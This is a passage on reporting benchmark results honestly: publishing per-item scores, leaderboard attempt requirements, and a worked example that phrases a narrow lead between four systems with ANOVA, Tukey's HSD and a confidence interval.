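The last row matters most, because readers who have the individual scores can run a different test or remove a faulty item themselves. Authors rarely publish these scores. Hu and colleagues checked the public files of 21 papers on root-cause analysis, and none contained enough data to recompute all the main comparisons. Leaderboards can enforce some of these rules. Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark for agents, requires at least five public attempts at each task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

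The wording should also match the evidence. Oh prefers "ranks first on this benchmark" to "state-of-the-art" when the lead is narrow or inconsistent, and suggests adding how often the leader won. For the top group in the example, an evaluator could write:

Four systems each processed the same five documents once. S1 had the highest mean score (73 out of 100), and S2 had the next highest (71). In a two-way ANOVA with Tukey's HSD (5% family-wise error rate, smallest significant gap 4.2 points), S1 scored significantly higher than every other system except S2. The 95% interval for S1's lead over S2 runs from −2.2 to 6.2 points, so these data establish neither that S1 is better nor that the two are equally good.
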